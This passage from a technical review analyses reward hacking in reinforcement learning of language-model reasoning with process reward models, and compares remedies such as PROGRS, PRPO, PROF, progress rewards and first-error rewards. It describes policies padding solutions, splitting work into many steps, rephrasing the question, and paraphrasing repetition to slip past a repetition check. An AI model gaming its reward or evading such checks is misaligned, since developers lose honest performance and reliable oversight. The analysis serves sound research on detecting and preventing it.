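As in the persuasion and online shopping runs, the training reward gave little warning of the collapse in *What Broke & Why* (2026). In one log, a behavioural reward stood at about 0.50 while exact match on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The team suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers, but the collapse recurred after they doubled it. This makes the limit an unlikely cause, but it does not prove the team's conclusion that the shape of the reward caused the collapse.

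The number of steps per solution is easy to record and would have revealed most of the exploits described here. Developers need to watch for both increases and decreases, because the same PRM can drive the count up or down depending on how its scores are combined. Step counts do not catch every failure, however. In the persuasion study, the overweighted policy kept changing people's minds but closed fewer deals, and its turn count might have looked normal.

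Length is harder to interpret, because longer output can mean more thorough reasoning. R1-Zero's solutions grew steadily longer as its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In the PURE run with doubled rewards, the useful signal was the length and repetitiveness of solutions that the checker had marked right. An average over all solutions would have hidden this signal, because the wrong ones had been repetitive all along.

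That signal appeared only four updates before the collapse. The team saved a checkpoint every 50 updates, so a person looking at each checkpoint would have noticed the problem too late. An automatic check at every update could have stopped the run in time and restored the checkpoint from update 350.

A repetition check may stop working if developers build it into the reward. Cheng and colleagues tried giving zero reward to correct answers that their repetition measure flagged. The policy switched to repeating the same content in different words, which the measure could not detect, and training still collapsed.

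## Changes to the reward that were tested as remedies

If a change to the reward removes one fault and accuracy recovers, that fault probably caused some of the loss. But most published remedies also reduce the overall influence of the step scores, which lowering w would do too. The fairest baseline for a remedy is therefore a plain weighted sum with the best value of w, and few papers include one.

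### Comparing wrong answers only with each other

A PRM can give a high score to a solution that reads well and is wrong. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that had to find the largest value of a fraction in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The solution's process score was 0.736, compared with an average of 0.643 for all the wrong answers to that question. Their method, PROGRS, subtracts this average from wrong answers only:

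right answer: advantage = normalised outcome + w × step score

wrong answer: advantage = normalised outcome + w × (step score − mean step score of the wrong answers)

The solution above then receives a bonus of 0.093w instead of 0.736w.

Here is an invented group of four with w = 4. A is a terse right answer and C a fluent wrong one.

| Output | Answer | Step score | Normalised outcome | Plain sum | Wrong answers centred | Right and wrong centred separately |
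|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.2 | +1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| B | right | 0.9 | +1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| C | wrong | 0.9 | −1 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | wrong | 0.4 | −1 | 0.6 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Under the plain sum, C beats A once w passes 2.9. Centring the wrong answers raises that threshold to 40. Centring the right answers too would undo most of this protection, because A scores far below B. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tried centring both in preliminary experiments, and performance dropped.

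Part of the protection comes from a lower effective weight on the step-level reward. Subtracting 0.65 from the step-level reward of wrong answers alone has the same effect on the ranking as adding 0.65w to the total reward of every right answer. In this group, the centred rule at w = 4 gives the outputs the same ranking and relative spacing as a plain sum at w = 1.74. However high the developer sets w, the equivalent plain weight stays below 3.1. The reduction is largest in groups whose wrong answers score highest, which a constant lower weight can't reproduce. The paper argues that centring leaves the expected update unchanged, but this would be true only if the rule subtracted the same amount from every output.

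With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight outputs per question, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for the same reward without centring and 68.4% for training on the outcome alone. Averaged over all six benchmarks, PROGRS scored 35.6, the uncentred reward 32.2 and outcome-only training 30.7, so the uncentred reward did no harm overall.

PROGRS also lowers a solution's score when neighbouring step scores vary a lot. A solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 gets 0.47 instead of 0.70. Without this penalty, the average fell to 32.5, almost as far as it did without centring.

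The uncentred version is a weak baseline because it adds a positive bonus to every output, right or wrong. Subtracting the mean of the whole group is more common. With four outputs per question, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues got 63.8% on MATH-500 with mean subtraction and 74.1% with PROGRS, although mean subtraction did slightly better on AIME24 and AMC. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS averaged 42.1 and the better outcome-only baseline averaged 42.6. The researchers did not sweep w, so a plain sum with a lower weight might have done as well.

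### Putting step scores on a fixed scale

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, keep a separate score for each step and shift it by the result of the whole solution:

advantage of a token = (score of its step − 0.5) ÷ 0.289 + (outcome − group mean)

The outcome is +1 or −1, minus a penalty for long solutions. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The formula has no w, which is equivalent to setting w to 1.

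Ignoring the length penalty, a step with a score of 0.9 contributes +1.38. If that step is in a wrong output, its advantage is −0.37 when the other seven of the eight outputs are right, but +1.13 when only one of the eight is right. The outcome reward therefore discourages fluent wrong solutions on easy questions but has little effect on them on hard ones.

On a 500-problem MATH test, PRPO beat outcome-only training by 3.2 points with a 1.5B policy and by 2.2 points with a 7B one. It beat training on a plain sum of the outcome and the average step score by only two problems with the 1.5B policy and five with the 7B one, differences that chance could easily explain.

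The fixed scale seems to have mattered more for stability. When Ding and colleagues used the same PRM but normalised the step scores within each group instead, accuracy rose at first and then dropped to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data. This is probably because group normalisation always puts some steps below average. If every step scores between 0.90 and 0.98, the fixed scale gives each of them at least +1.38, but group normalisation gives the lower ones a negative advantage and so discourages good steps. The reported accuracies, 64.4% with the fixed scale and 64.0% without it, do not reflect the collapse because the team stopped each run early.

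The placement of step boundaries mattered even more. PRPO cuts each output at up to five points where the policy is most uncertain about the next token. Cutting it into equal pieces instead lowered accuracy to 29.8%, and cutting at random points lowered it to 2.4%. Badly placed boundaries can ruin training even when the PRM and the formula stay the same. PRPO's method also requires a developer to choose the number of cuts and the minimum distance between them.

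### Filtering outputs instead of rewarding steps

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the step scores from the reward, leaving only the outcome reward, and uses them to choose which outputs to train on. With its method, PROF, the policy writes eight outputs per question and trains on four, split as evenly between right and wrong answers as the group allows. PROF keeps the right answers with the highest average step scores. One variant keeps the wrong answers with the lowest scores, and another picks wrong answers at random.

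If PROF kept one right and one wrong answer from the group in the table, the first variant would choose B and D. The fluent wrong answer C would then get neither reward nor penalty, so the policy may keep making that kind of mistake. This could be why the random variant did better with a Llama policy (25.4 against 22.7 on average), since the PRM was trained on text from Qwen models.

The filter is fairly imprecise. A Claude model judged that 26.3% of the correct answers from an untrained Qwen model contained flawed reasoning. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, 6% of correct answers contained flawed reasoning with PROF, compared with 8% with GRPO.

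Ye and colleagues also varied how many outputs the policy wrote per question while still training on four. With four outputs, PROF discards nothing, so this setting corresponds to w = 0. With 8, 12 and 16, it selects increasingly strongly for high step scores among the right answers. As the number of outputs grew, accuracy rose and then fell, and it fell later in the variant that ignores the step scores of wrong answers. Strong selection on an imperfect score was apparently enough to cause the fall, as in the best-of-n experiments with a gold reward model. Adding the two rewards together cannot have caused it, because PROF does not add them.

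### Rewarding progress

A different remedy changes what the step score measures. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success:

step reward = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

One remedy rewards each step by how much it changes the chance that a second model, the prover, would reach the right answer from that point. This chance is the share of the prover's attempts that would succeed, and a trained verifier estimates it during training. Restating the question leaves the chance unchanged, so it earns no step-level reward. When the researchers used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, without subtracting its chance before the step, the policy learned to write only rephrasings of the question.

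The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises a model's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. If the prover is this model with four attempts at each solution, its chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the step earns a reward of 0.42. With 32 attempts, its chance rises from 0.97 to almost 1, so the reward is only 0.03. If the prover is the policy itself, the expected update is the same as in outcome-only training.

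Progress rewards raised the test accuracy of two Gemma models by more than seven percentage points over outcome-only training, and the models needed about a sixth as many samples. Setlur and colleagues chose the weight on validation data. The best values were 5 for the two-billion-parameter model and 3 for the nine-billion-parameter model, and most values between 0.5 and 6 helped. A step that changes the chance of success by 0.1 contributes only 0.5 at a weight of 5, so these weights are less extreme than they look next to the 0.3 in other sweeps.

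The wide range of useful weights suggests that rewarding progress is safer than rewarding the raw chance of success. But the range may also have been wide because the policy had a KL penalty and could write at most 512 tokens, which left little room for padding. The main training comparison is with the outcome reward alone, so it doesn't show how much the policy would have improved if an ordinary PRM's reward had been added to the outcome reward with a well-tuned weight.

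Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build on the same idea. Their model estimates h, the probability that a step is the first to make the solution unrecoverable, given that all earlier steps were sound. The step reward is ln(1 − h), which is never positive. For a three-step solution with h = 0.02, 0.05 and 0.50, the rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.69. Their sum is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct. In this example, that probability is 0.47.

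As with the Clip rule, padding can't raise this total, but stopping early can unless the model assigns a high h to an unfinished solution. Zhang and colleagues report that training on their reward alone performed about as well as training on checked answers. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) replaces the learned reward model with the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer, measured at successive points in its solution.

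### Using only the first error

Benchmarks mostly test whether a process reward model (PRM) can find the first wrong step, but developers usually train on its scores for all steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to find the first wrong step. Right answers receive a reward of 1 and need no step scores. In a wrong answer, the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. The tokens before that step receive a reward of w, and the rest receive 0. The method then subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

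When the weight w is below 1, even a fluent wrong answer earns less than any right one. Accuracy still fell at the highest weight tested with Qwen3-4B-Base. The last two columns show the share of AIME24 and AIME25 problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 128 attempts.

| w | Average of eight benchmarks, % | AIME, one attempt, % | AIME, 128 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (outcome only) | 33.7 | 15.4 | 49.9 |
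| 0.3 | 35.3 | 18.4 | 55.4 |
| 0.5 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.7 | 35.4 | 16.5 | 54.0 |
| 0.9 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 54.8 |

The GRPO row differs slightly from a run at w = 0 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, outcome-only training averaged 34.0, so the gain at the best weight is 1.4 points rather than 1.7.

On AIME, single-attempt accuracy was highest at the lowest weight and fell steadily as the weight increased. This decline doesn't show in the eight-benchmark average. At w = 0.9, the policy could still solve about as many problems when given 128 attempts, so it had mainly become less consistent.

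The advantages may explain this. Suppose half the outputs in a group are right, and the rewarded openings make up a third of each wrong output. At w = 0.3, tokens in right answers get an advantage of +0.45 and tokens in the openings get −0.25. At w = 0.9, they get +0.35 and +0.25, so training reinforces a good opening to a wrong answer almost as strongly as a right answer. A fluent wrong answer can therefore do damage even if it ranks below a right one, as long as the gap between them is small.

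The first version of the method rewarded the entire sound opening of a solution, and the policy learned to split its work into many short steps. It used 26 steps on an algebra problem that a later version solved in four. Liu and colleagues fixed this by not rewarding the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the question, and the average score rose from 34.4 to 35.4. The method also requires choosing the PRM threshold, the length of this unrewarded stretch, and whether to set negative advantages in the openings to zero. Zeroing them helped one model and hurt two others.

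### Letting the weight follow the success rate

He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, make the weight on the process reward proportional to the share of right answers in the group. If two of eight outputs are right, the weight is a quarter of its maximum. This is meant to let the policy explore freely while a problem is hard and to correct its reasoning once it can solve the problem.

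In one tested remedy, a judge model groups consecutive sound or faulty steps into stretches. In a right answer, tokens in a sound stretch keep the advantage they would have under outcome-only training, while tokens in a faulty stretch have the step-level reward's weight subtracted from theirs. In a wrong answer, stretches that led to the final answer keep their penalty, and the others get zero. Mistakenly approving a bad step therefore adds nothing to its advantage, and repeating good steps earns no extra reward.

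With a 1.5B policy, this method averaged 50.1 on five benchmarks after 140 updates, compared with 49.6 for outcome-only training after 850. With a 7B policy, it averaged 67.2 after 214 updates, compared with 65.3 after 400. The judge's size made little difference. On four benchmarks, the 1.5B policy averaged 51.6 with a 32B judge and 51.3 with a 4B judge.

He and colleagues compared the changing weight with outcome-only training, not with a constant weight, so these results do not show that changing the weight helped. They also dropped solutions that received no process reward, so the two methods trained on different data. They chose the 1.5B checkpoint partly by its score on AIME25, one of the five test sets.

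The rule turns off the step reward when every output in a group is wrong, even though the PRM could supply the entire training signal there. This protects the policy from the PRM's mistakes on the hardest questions, but it also removes the PRM's useful feedback on them. PROGRS and the first-error method still train on these groups.

### Updating the step model during training

In 2025, Cui and colleagues introduced PRIME, which updates the step model together with the policy so that its scores keep up with the policy's changing text. An ordinary PRM would need new step labels for each update. PRIME instead uses an implicit PRM, whose step scores add up to a score for the whole solution. Training fits that total to whether the answer checker marks the final answer correct, so PRIME needs no step labels.

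Updating the step model should help most against errors that spread during training. The model would be trained on more and more of the padded outputs from the earlier worked example, each labeled "wrong", so their scores would fall. But the label covers the whole solution, so the model may lower the score of a step that was not at fault.

Ye and colleagues similarly object that step models trained alongside the policy lack accurate step scores. Zhang and colleagues used an implicit PRM, without updating it, to guide step-by-step search. On MATH500 with 100 candidates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 52.6% with the implicit PRM, 60.1% with an ordinary PRM and 64.1% with their own model. This suggests that implicit step scores are less accurate to begin with, but it doesn't show whether updating the PRM makes up for that.

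A step-level reward model doesn't always need updating as the policy improves. In the progress-reward experiments, the policy surpassed both provers within a few updates, but the frozen verifier continued to help. Setlur and colleagues expected further gains from updating the prover but did not test this.

A developer who updates the step model during training should compare weights over complete runs, because the effect of a given weight w changes as the step model's scores change. The best weight early in training may be wrong later.

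### Weighted sums at a single weight

Three of these papers compare their method with a plain weighted sum on several policies. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Ding and colleagues used 500 MATH problems, while the other two teams averaged over five and eight benchmarks respectively. For PROF, the last column shows the better of its two variants.

| Work | Policy | Outcome only | Plain weighted sum | Proposed method |
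|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues (PRPO) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61.2 | 64.0 | 64.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Ye and colleagues (PROF) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |
| Liu and colleagues (first error) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
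| | Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The weighted sum did worse than outcome-only training in six of the eight comparisons. All eight used the same PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so the PRM's quality alone can't explain why the sum hurt in those six and helped in the other two. One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues stopped each run early, which would hide a later decline.

Each comparison shows the weighted sum at only one setting. Ye and colleagues took their weight of 0.8 from the sweep by Zou and colleagues, who had trained a different policy. With that weight, Ye and colleagues' policy produced less varied output and its solutions grew longer without limit, which are signs of too much weight on the step scores. A lower weight might have prevented both problems.

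The size of PROF's gain also depends on the baseline. Ye and colleagues report in their abstract that PROF improves accuracy by over 4% compared with blending the rewards. The gain over outcome-only training in the table is between 1.8 and 3.0 points.

A weaker PRM hardly changed the result of blending. On the 7B policy, the weighted sum averaged 47.5 with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and 47.3 with the larger one. Random scoring errors should have done more harm with the weaker PRM. The similar scores fit better with a fault that both PRMs share, such as giving long, repetitive solutions a high average score, although each result comes from a single run.

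### Setting the process weight

Before choosing w, a developer should put the two rewards on comparable scales by dividing each by how much it varies within a group, measured after any summing over steps. Otherwise a weight of 5 on progress rewards can't be compared with a weight of 0.3 on normalised PRM scores. Given the collapse in the PRPO experiment, estimating the scale once from a large early batch seems safer than recomputing it for every group.

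The sweep should cover zero and several positive weights. Spacing the positive weights by roughly a factor of three, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, covers a wide range with few runs. If accuracy is still rising at the highest weight, the sweep should extend to higher weights until accuracy stops rising. The run at zero must match the others in everything except the weight, including the starting policy, the normalisation and the number of outputs per question.

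If a remedy adds its own settings, the developer has to tune those too, and should give the plain weighted sum a similar number of trial runs. Otherwise the remedy may perform better only because it was tuned more. A filter such as PROF has no weight w, but the number of outputs generated per question still needs a sweep, because generating more of them strengthens the PRM's influence.

Developers should choose the weight by the accuracy of final answers on held-out questions, since the persuasion study showed that training results can favour the wrong run. These questions must also be separate from the benchmarks in the final report. With 2,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of one score is about 1.1 percentage points. If the true goal includes sound reasoning, developers should also grade the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers.

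Repeating every run takes a lot of compute, but a developer can repeat just the run at zero and those at the two best weights. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A two-point gain would then be fairly convincing, but a one-point gain would not. If several weights perform equally well, as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 did in the first-error sweep, the lowest is safer because the best weight may fall with longer training.

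During every run, the developer should log the number of steps and the solution length, separately for right and wrong answers, because most of the exploits described earlier changed the step count or the length. When Ding and colleagues trained on step scores alone, for example, the outputs shrank to short, meaningless strings. A sudden rise or fall in either measure is a reason to stop the run, read some outputs and go back to an earlier checkpoint, even if the reward is still rising.
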